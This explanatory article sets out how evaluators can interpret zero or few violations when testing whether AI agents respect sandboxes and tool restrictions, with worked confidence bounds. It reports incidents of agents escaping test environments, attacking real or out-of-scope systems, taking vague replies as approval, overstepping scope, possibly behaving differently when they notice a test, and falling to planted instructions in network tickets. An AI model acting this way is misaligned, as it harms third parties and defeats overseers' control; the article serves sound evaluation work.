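# What randomised test runs can show about whether AI agents respect sandboxes and tool restrictions

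## What is measured when an agent's restrictions are tested?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, such as reading a file, running a command and choosing the next action based on the result. Developers use sandboxes and tool restrictions to limit what agents may do. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. A tool restriction limits which tools an agent may use, or what it may use them for, and may be set by an instruction or enforced by software. To find out whether agents keep within their limits, developers and outside evaluators run them many times on test tasks and count the runs in which an agent oversteps. What this count establishes, especially when it is zero, depends partly on statistics and partly on the design of the test.

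The running example is a coding agent that fixes bugs in one repository, a project's store of source code. It is allowed to edit files only there, and its sandbox has no internet access. An evaluator gives it 500 tasks, and afterwards the log contains no edits outside the repository and no external connections.

### Three claims behind one result

A reader might take that log as support for any of three claims: that the agent does not try to cross the limit (restraint), that it could not cross the limit if it tried (containment), or that the limit is set up as its owner believes (configuration).

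A log that shows no internet use is evidence of restraint only if it would also have recorded failed attempts. It is almost no evidence of containment, because the firewall wasn't tested if no agent tried to get past it. It also doesn't show that the sandbox was configured correctly, since the internet connection may have been left on by mistake and no agent used it.

Incidents in 2026 show that the claims can fail separately. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July, models from OpenAI exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, a failure of both containment and restraint. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.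 A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open in those runs, so the models broke no barrier to reach it, although the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

It is harder to say what the six runs show about restraint. The task was to attack a target, and for most of the time the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In four of the runs, the model came to recognise that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, but that fraction measures none of the three claims, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had a live connection.

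A test can also be misconfigured without any agent crossing a limit. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses to measure attack skills. A setup error started two OpenAI models further inside the network than intended. Mathur mentions no out-of-scope action by either model, but the error meant that they took a different test from the one planned.

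### Runs, violations and rates

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start. A violation is an action that breaks a stated restriction or goes outside the authorised scope, as defined before the test. The violation rate is the probability that a run drawn from a stated population of runs contains a violation. Evaluators estimate it as the share of observed runs with at least one violation.

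Counting runs gives a different number from counting actions. AISI's *Incident Report* on its cyber testing of July 2026 lists 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). The same episode shows why testers need to define what is unsanctioned before they count. OpenAI notes that AISI meant the simulated network to be the boundary but had not told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

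Whether an agent finished its task also doesn't show whether it violated a restriction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on vaguely worded requests to administer software systems, notes that an agent that force-deletes a protected branch of a code repository may have done exactly what the task asked. The paper therefore scores each run by the boundaries the agent crossed. One score marks runs in which the agent acted on the wrong object, another marks runs in which it went beyond the authorised scope or used a broader command than necessary, and the "overstep rate" is the fraction of runs with either fault. A separate rate covers runs in which the agent neither completed the intended action nor overstepped. These runs matter in any test of restrictions, because an agent that gets stuck early is counted as having committed no violation even though it has shown no restraint.

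The definition of a violation also has to cover ambiguous cases. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with the developer's filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Whether such a run counts as a violation depends on the definition, and an evaluator who chooses the definition after seeing the transcripts can raise or lower the rate.

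The three percentages include only completed attacks, so the zero for GPT-5.5 means that it completed none. AISI also saw agents take unsanctioned steps towards an attack, such as creating fake identities. Counting every run with any unsanctioned step would therefore give equal or higher percentages.

An attempted violation is a prohibited action that the agent initiates, whether or not it succeeds. A completed violation is an attempt that takes effect. If the coding agent sends a request to an outside server and the firewall drops it, the run contains an attempted violation but not a completed one. Attempted violations are better evidence about the agent's restraint than completed ones. A run tests containment only if the agent attempts a violation, which may happen in few runs or none.

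Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured both attempted and completed violations. Their agents handled transfers in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transaction. Software blocked prohibited transfers in one version of the environment and recorded them but let them through in the other. On prompts that required some arithmetic before the transfer, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed a violation in 41%. Yu, Carroll and Bentley interpret the gap as misconduct that enforcement had hidden.

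A simpler explanation for the gap between 82% attempted and 41% completed violations may be that half of the runs were blocked. The experiment had 50 prompts of this type per version, but both percentages refer to 100 runs, so they seem to pool the two versions. In one version, violations could not be completed. If the model behaved identically in both, 82 attempts would produce 41 completions, which is the published figure. The 41% would then reflect how many runs the experimenters chose to block, and the 82% would describe the agent's behaviour. The advice to report attempts separately still holds, and this example arguably strengthens it.

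### What varies from one run to the next

Two runs of the coding agent may have different outcomes for several reasons. The evaluator may have drawn a different task for each run. Even on the same task, the model may produce different output, because a language model normally picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw. The environment can also vary, for example when a server responds slowly or a process crashes. In Mathur's report, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs, leaving 11 to count. Finally, the evaluator may have given the two runs different conditions, such as a strict instruction in one and a loose one in the other.

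For ordinary benchmarks, where answers are scored right or wrong, statisticians have separated the variation due to the choice of tasks from the variation in the model's output. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The variance of the average score then comes partly from which questions were drawn and partly from how the model's answers to a given question vary. Repeating each question reduces only the second part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and stresses that rerunning a fixed set of questions cannot reveal the data noise.

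Running a single task many times can give a badly wrong estimate of how often an agent violates its restrictions across tasks. Two agents might each have a violation rate of 1% over all coding tasks, but the first has a 1% chance of a violation on every task, while the second always commits a violation on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. If the evaluator draws a new task at random for each run, the number of violations has the same distribution for both agents. If the evaluator picks one task at random and runs it 1,000 times, the first agent will show about ten violations, while the second will, with 99% probability, show none.

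Whether task variation matters depends on which tasks the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that uncertainty is larger for the latter. An evaluator who cares only about 50 particular tasks can ignore how they were chosen, but most people who read a violation rate want to know about tasks that weren't tested.

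Some evaluators remove randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always produces its most probable next piece of text. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. For example, an agent that makes a single yes-or-no decision and oversteps 10% of the time in normal use will never overstep at temperature zero, so a test at that setting would find no violations. Yu and colleagues ran all their experiments at temperature zero, so their percentages measure how many prompts led to a violation, not how often a given prompt would lead to one.

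Random sampling and random assignment are easy to confuse, but a test can use either without the other. Random sampling means drawing tasks or runs by chance from a defined population, so that results can be generalised to it. Random assignment means deciding by chance which runs get which condition, so that differences in results can be attributed to the condition. If evaluators sample 500 tasks at random from a company's records and run them all under one instruction, they can estimate the rate for those records but can't tell whether the instruction had any effect. If they write 40 tasks themselves and randomly assign two instructions to them, they can learn whether the wording matters on such tasks, but they would still need a sample of the company's tasks to estimate its rate.

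In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and Zhang (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on paired scenarios, identical except that one version of the prompt left out the passage spelling out what the agent had authority to do. Removing that passage raised the share of runs in which the agent went out of scope from 0.0% to 17.1%. Since the scenarios were otherwise the same, their difficulty cannot explain the rise. In Anthropic's six runs, its newest model stopped on realising that the target was real and an older one carried on, but the two models met different scenarios, so the scenarios cannot be ruled out as the cause. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

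### A rate and its upper bound

A count of violations is usually modelled by treating each run as a trial with two possible outcomes, violation or none, and the same probability of a violation, p. This probability is the same for every run, even if some tasks are more tempting than others, as long as the evaluator draws a fresh task at random each time. In that case, p is the average probability of a violation over the whole population of tasks.

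Suppose that 200 such runs contain 2 violations. The observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could well be higher, and an upper confidence bound estimates how high it could plausibly be. The exact method finds the largest true rate, p, at which 200 runs would still produce 2 or fewer violations 5% of the time, which is about 3.1%. The usual shortcut is less safe when violations are rare. It uses the standard error formula that Miller gives for yes-or-no scores, √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs and the observed rate is used for p. Here the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which gives an upper bound of only about 2.2%. With no violations, the standard error comes out as zero, so that case needs a different formula.

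The 5% means that if the test were repeated many times, the upper bound would fall below the true rate no more than 5% of the time. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, explains its 90% intervals in a similar way, as ranges that would contain the true accuracy in 90% of repeated experiments of the same size. More precisely, each repetition produces its own range, and about 90% of those ranges contain the true value. An upper bound follows the same principle but limits the value on one side only.

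The probability that the true rate in the example lies below 3.1% depends on the test data and on how common different true rates are among the agents being tested. The calculation of the bound uses only the data, so it does not show that this probability is 95%. Suppose that every agent an evaluator tests has a true rate of 4%. A test of 200 runs will occasionally show only 2 violations, and the evaluator will then report a bound of 3.1%, which will be wrong every time. If every agent instead has a true rate of 0.1%, the same 2 violations give the same bound, and it is always right. The probability that the rate lies below 3.1% is therefore zero in the first case and 100% in the second. A Bayesian analysis starts from an explicit assumption about which rates are plausible and can then attach a probability to the rate itself, but that probability is only as good as the assumption.

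### What every count assumes

A bound of 3.1% describes the tested agent's real conduct only if several conditions hold, and calculating the bound does not test any of them. One condition is that the population of runs is defined, including the tasks, the model version, the prompt, the tools, and how much time or computing the agent gets. Qu and Zhang's result shows how much changing one passage of the prompt can change the violation rate, so an agent has no single violation rate unless these details are specified.

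The runs have to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities in another. They are not independent if one run leaves files behind for the next, or if 500 tasks are light rewordings of five.

Each run must also offer a real opportunity to violate the restrictions. If the coding agent can easily fix all its assigned bugs inside the repository, it has no reason to look elsewhere, and the violation count stays at zero regardless of what the agent would do under pressure. The test must then detect any violations that occur. Yu and colleagues could assume perfect detection in a simulated bank with one numerical limit, but they note that detection in real systems may be imperfect.

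Lastly, the test has to resemble the target use, the real use of the agent that a claim is about. Differences between the two can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests do not represent average production traffic, where one would expect fewer failures. AISI says the main limitation of its Astra results is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. If an agent behaves better under observation, the measured failure rate would be too low. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added to its account of the alignment tests that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

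## What does it prove if no violation is seen?

A clean result is evidence against high violation rates, but it does not prove that an agent never violates its restrictions. More clean runs are evidence against lower rates too. The coding agent's 500 clean runs put an upper confidence bound of about 0.6%, or one run in 167, on its violation rate if the conditions above hold. A true rate of one run in 1,000 is still quite compatible with that log.

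### From clean runs to an upper bound

If an agent's violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in a single run is 1 − p. If runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n.

If an agent completes 500 runs without a violation, that is strong evidence against a violation rate of 1%, because an agent with that rate would do so only 0.7% of the time. It is hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because an agent with that rate would do so 61% of the time.

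The upper bound lies between those two rates, at the point where a clean result would happen exactly 5% of the time. Finding it takes three steps:

1. Set the probability of a clean result to 5%: (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take the nth root of both sides: 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n).
3. Solve for p: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 500 runs, 0.05^(1/500) is 0.9940, which gives a bound of 0.60%.

The bound is roughly 3/n when p is small, which can be worked out without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms in the first step gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Both simplifications raise the estimate, so it is always slightly higher than the exact bound.

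Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented it to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Even with 20 patients the rule is close, giving 15% where the exact formula gives 14%. The 1995 paper applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

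A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two dyes were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The clean record therefore can't show that the new dye is safer, or even that it is no worse.

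The exact formula, which is older than the shortcut, is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson (1934) worked out in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* for any number of events in a sample. They also supplied charts for planning sample size.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

The table shows the upper bound after a given number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
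|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Ten clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of one in four. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents do, applies the formula to a rule that relaxes human review of an agent's actions after ten clean approvals. It acknowledges that ten "was chosen rather than derived".

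To plan a test that could put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate below a target p, an evaluator needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up, all without a violation. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

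Each tenfold reduction in the target rate requires about ten times as many runs. The same sample sizes appear in other work on bounding rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 for tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives 2,995 for bounding false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. It adds that the evaluator must fix the sample size beforehand, because a test that stops when the results look good needs a different method.

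These run counts are enough only if every run is clean, and even a good agent may not manage that. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 runs to show a violation rate below 1%. An agent whose true rate is 0.5% meets the target but has only a 22% chance of finishing them all without a violation. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%. An evaluator who expects a rate close to the target should therefore plan more runs and allow for a few violations.

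Tests of this size also often miss problems that exist. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a procedure for auditing AI research agents that includes a zero-event test. The test requires 90 runs to rule out a 5% rate at 99% confidence, and the paper's audits used 96. An event that occurs in 1% of runs would have a 38% chance of not appearing in 96 runs. This is consistent with the bound, which only concerns rates of about 5% and above, but a reader who took the clean result to mean "this doesn't happen" would often be wrong.

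A percentage alone is not enough to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of how AI developers report zero or near-zero results, points out that "0%" without a number of runs or a rounding rule may not mean that the count was zero. For example, 4 violations in 1,000 runs become 0% when rounded to a whole number. The upper bound for that result is about 0.9%, three times the bound for zero violations in 1,000 runs. It must also be clear what the developer counted. Among the results in the audit, OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither number can simply be used as n in the formula.

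### Why the usual error bars fail at zero

Most error bars in reports on language models use the normal approximation, in which the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. When a test finds no violations, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the evaluator did 5 runs or 5,000.

*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) explains that the common approximations for confidence intervals cannot be used when no adverse events occur in a medical study, and are inaccurate when only a few occur. It recommends the exact method in both cases.

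*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the same failure in tests of language models. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals shrank to a single point and others extended below 0% or above 100%. To measure how often such intervals are wrong, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

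The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, most of which are far from zero. The normal interval does much worse for rare violations. If an agent's true violation rate is 1%, a test of 100 runs will show no violations 37% of the time. The interval is then 0% to 0%, which doesn't contain 1%, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

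More careful methods give intervals of different widths when no violation is seen, but no valid 95% upper bound after n clean runs can be below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 500 clean runs, this limit is about 0.6%. Suppose a method reported 0.5% instead. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.55% would produce 500 clean runs 6.3% of the time, and each time the reported bound would be too low. The method would then be wrong more than 5% of the time for that agent, so its confidence level would be below 95%. The same reasoning rules out any bound below the limit.

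*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) extends this argument from yes-or-no outcomes to measured costs, for learning algorithms that must keep costs below a safety threshold. Even if every measured cost is the same, the average cost of the process can exceed the threshold, because high-cost cases may be rare and not yet have appeared. A bound calculated from the variation in the sample therefore needs an extra term that stays above zero when the variation is zero.

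### One clean result with four upper limits

Two evaluators can report different upper limits for the same clean result without either making a mistake. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help run computer networks. The agents read tickets, logs and chat messages, some of which contained planted instructions to do something unsafe, such as changing a device's configuration without approval. Three small language models each faced 80 of these attack scenarios, 40 crude and 40 more plausible, which makes 240 runs. The agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of the runs with no protection, and in none when a software gate checked every proposed change against trusted approval records.

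The count of zero violations applies to the models and the gate together, since the models kept proposing unsafe actions and the gate blocked them. Shayoni and colleagues report an upper limit of 1.58% on the violation rate, and other standard methods give lower limits.

| Method | Formula for zero violations | Upper limit for 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3/n | 1.25% |
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 1.24% |
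| Exact, two-sided 95% | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 1.53% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 3.84/(n + 3.84) | 1.58% |

The rule of three differs from the exact one-sided bound only through the two small simplifications described earlier. The step from 1.24% to 1.53% comes instead from how the methods divide the permitted 5% of errors. A one-sided upper bound can only be wrong by being too low, so all 5% goes to that error. A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit and allows each to be wrong 2.5% of the time. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and can't be wrong, because no rate is below zero, but the upper limit still gets only 2.5%. A "95%" interval at zero therefore gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide for users of its statistics software, explains.

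An evaluator would need about 296 clean runs to bring the exact two-sided limit down to 1.24%, compared with 240 for the one-sided limit. The one-sided limit suits a claim such as "the violation rate is below 1.5%", because the only concern is that the rate might be too high. It is also less cautious, so a report should state which limit it uses.

The normal approximation calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so when that rate is zero, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval instead calculates a standard error from each possible true rate p, and includes p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. When the observed rate is zero, the highest p in the interval satisfies p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for p gives 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For 240 runs, this upper limit is 1.58%.

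Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer the exact method or Wilson's. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that an exact interval contains the true rate at least as often as promised, and that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. However, exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues consider them overly conservative and recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether changes to an agent have made it worse, proves its guarantee with the exact interval but computes Wilson's in practice, on the grounds that the two have similar coverage.

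The case for Wilson's method is weak when the results are clean. For 240 clean runs, its two-sided upper limit is higher than the exact one, so it gives the wider interval. The one-sided version, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645, gives a bound of 1.11%, which is too low compared with the exact 1.24%. An agent with a true violation rate of 1.12% would produce 240 clean runs 6.7% of the time, so the bound would be wrong more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. An evaluator who wants a one-sided bound on a clean result should use the exact formula, which is also the simplest to calculate.

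All four limits are calculated as if the 240 runs were independent, although each scenario was run three times, once with each model. The limits are confidence bounds, so none of them gives the probability that the true rate lies below it.

### Zero violations compared with one or two

The exact method also works when a test finds violations, as in the earlier example of 2 violations in 200 runs. For one violation, the evaluator finds the violation rate p at which a test would produce at most one violation 5% of the time. The probability of no violations is (1 − p)^n, as before. The probability of exactly one is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), because the violation could occur in any of the n runs. Setting their sum to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 4.7/n when n is large. For two violations, the sum also includes the probability of exactly two, and the result is about 6.3/n.

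| Violations observed | Approximate upper bound | Exact bound for 240 runs | Runs needed to rule out a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.24% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.96% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.60% | 628 |

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because it is no longer simple once an event has occurred. People comparing several options may then use the rule for the one with no events and another method for the rest, which makes the comparison inconsistent. Using the exact method for every row, as in the table, avoids this.

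The first violation raises the bound by a bit more than half, but people tend to treat the difference between "no violations" and "one violation" as larger than that. Luck alone can easily produce this difference. If an agent's true rate would produce an average of one violation per test, a test has a 37% chance of containing none and the same chance of containing exactly one.

NetInjectBench, for example, tested a defence in which a second call to the same model judged whether the proposed action was safe. With this defence, Llama 3.1 took no unsafe action in 80 attack runs and Mistral took one, which gives upper bounds of 3.7% and 5.8% on their true rates of unsafe actions. If the true rates were equal, the single unsafe action would have been equally likely to come from either model, so this result is no basis for choosing Llama over Mistral.

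Kaur asks how well a clean result and a single failure each distinguish between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. A single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, at which it is about 7 times as likely, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it provides almost no evidence, and a single failure is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. In both comparisons, seeing one failure instead of none shifts the likelihood ratio towards the higher rate by a factor of about two.

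For some questions, though, the first violation matters far more than its effect on the bound suggests. One confirmed violation proves that the agent can commit one under the test's conditions, whereas no number of clean runs can prove that it can't. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* therefore reports any observed event separately from the bound on its rate. If the coding agent edits a file outside its repository just once, its owner can investigate and fix the cause, even if the bound on the violation rate has hardly changed.

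## What does the bound mean for an agent used thousands of times?

An upper bound on the violation rate describes one run, but people who deploy an agent usually run it many times. If each run independently has probability p of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a true rate of 1%, which 300 clean runs only just exclude, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 runs is 99.996%.

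| True violation rate | At least one violation in 100 uses | In 1,000 uses | In 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The coding agent's 500 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of 0.6%. At that rate, 1,000 uses would produce six violations on average. This average is N × p and, unlike the probabilities in the table, doesn't depend on the uses being independent.

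The bound for one run also gives a bound for many. After n clean runs, 1 − p is at least 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, so the probability of at least one violation in N uses is at most 1 − 0.05^(N/n). When N equals n, this upper bound is 95%, so 500 clean runs rule out only a risk above 95% for the next 500 uses. To lower the bound to 5% for 1,000 uses, an evaluator would need about 58,400 clean runs, or about 58 for every use.

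Tests are usually much smaller than real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A test can therefore miss failures simply because it is too small, even if its queries are just like the real ones.

The formula uses a single average rate, which can mislead a company that uses the agent for the same job every night. In the earlier example, the agent always commits a violation on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. If the company picks one of those tasks at random and runs it for 1,000 nights, there is a 99% chance of no violations and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average number of violations is still ten.

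### Runs, tool calls and hours

The same log gives different bounds in different units. If each of the 500 clean runs had 40 tool calls and took 15 minutes, the log contains 20,000 clean tool calls and 125 clean hours. The rule of three gives bounds of 0.6% per run, 0.015% per tool call, and 2.4 violations per 100 hours. The bound per call is 40 times lower than the bound per run because each run has 40 chances to go wrong, so it isn't stronger evidence.

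The unit matters when real runs differ in length from test runs. Suppose real tasks take 400 tool calls. If every call carries the same risk, the bound per run rises from 0.6% to 5.8%. If the risk lies in one decision per task, such as what to do about a missing permission, the bound stays at 0.6%. A log without violations cannot show which is true, so it is safer to test runs as long as the real ones.

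Aviation engineers have to make a similar choice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest that a failure rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing.

Mixing units can make a result impossible to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) led to a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. The percentage of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users, is therefore unknown.

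### Violations that take several steps

An agent may need to get past several obstacles to leave its sandbox. Evaluators sometimes test each obstacle separately, starting the agent from a prepared state just before it. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a test establishes if the agent never gets past the obstacle.

The paper's example has four steps and ten failed attempts at each, where an attempt is one try at one step. The aim is to show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps in real use. The 40 failures support this claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

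For simplicity, this example assumes that all steps have the same success probability. At 8.8% per step, 40 failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time, so the test cannot exclude that value. An agent that has to pass all four steps in a row then succeeds with probability 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. In 169 attempts, such a streak could start at 166 points, so the total risk is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs only four successes in any of its attempts. The chance of that is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11.

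An owner who wipes the sandbox after each run is therefore in a better position than one whose agent keeps its files between runs, even if both rely on the same test.

The calculation also requires the success probability at each step to stay below the tested limit whatever happened at earlier steps, not just on average. Suppose an agent would succeed at every step in 1% of deployments and at none in the rest. Each step, tested from a fresh deployment, would then have a success rate of 1%. If two steps were independent, the chance of completing both would be 0.01%, but here it is 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this requirement.

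### Predicting the next runs

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the next runs will be free of violations. It starts from a prior, an assumption about which violation rates are plausible. The simplest prior, called the uniform prior, treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

With a uniform prior, the probability of n clean runs is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which works out at 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability of m more clean runs after n clean ones:

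(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 300 clean runs, the probability that the next run is clean is 301/302, or 99.7%. The probability that the next 300 are all clean is 301/601, or about 50%, and for the next 1,000 it is 23%.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern for software that runs continuously. After any period without a failure, an observer with no other information should expect a 50% chance that the software will run equally long again without failing. For example, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting even odds of a billion more.

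The uniform prior is very pessimistic for most agents. It gives a 50% chance that the violation rate is above one half, and only a 1% chance that it is below 1%. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Assumption before the test | Chance of 300 clean runs | Chance of 300 more after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | 0.3% | 50% |
| More weight on rates near 0% and 100% (the Jeffreys prior, a common default) | 3.3% | 71% |
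| All rates equally plausible, then 10,000 earlier clean runs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| 10% chance of no violations ever, otherwise all rates equally plausible | 10% | 99% |
| 10% chance of no violations ever, otherwise a rate of 0.1% | 77% | 77% |

An evaluator who can count 10,000 earlier clean runs as evidence is confident after the test, but was just as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which an observer wants to believe, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one version of their calculation, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

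That example uses priors that give no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Allowing for an agent that never commits a violation can make the test look much more powerful. If all other rates are equally plausible, 300 clean runs raise the probability of "never" from 10% to 97%, because most of those rates would have produced a violation. If the only alternative is a rate of 0.1%, the same runs raise it to only 13%. The conclusion depends on how much prior probability the evaluator gave to low but nonzero rates, and 300 runs provide little evidence about those.

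Such rates occur in language models. Jones and colleagues sampled many outputs for each query and found that many queries had a small probability, often below 1%, of producing the unwanted behaviour, including queries that the model refused most of the time.

### What could justify a strong prior?

Littlewood and Strigini show that experience with similar products, the most obvious basis for an optimistic prior, usually provides less confidence than people expect. If a development method has met its target in all of n past projects, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will do so again, which is 86% after five projects. Even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

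An older model's test results can be a poor guide to how a newer model will behave. In AISI's simulated test, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks on out-of-scope software, but GPT-6 Astra completed such attacks in more than a quarter of its runs.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider simple designs, small changes to a trusted product, and mathematical proof. All three can help, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. Combining a good development record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, though in their view not dramatically more.

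### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

The classic work on this limit came from aviation and other fields where software failures can kill. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

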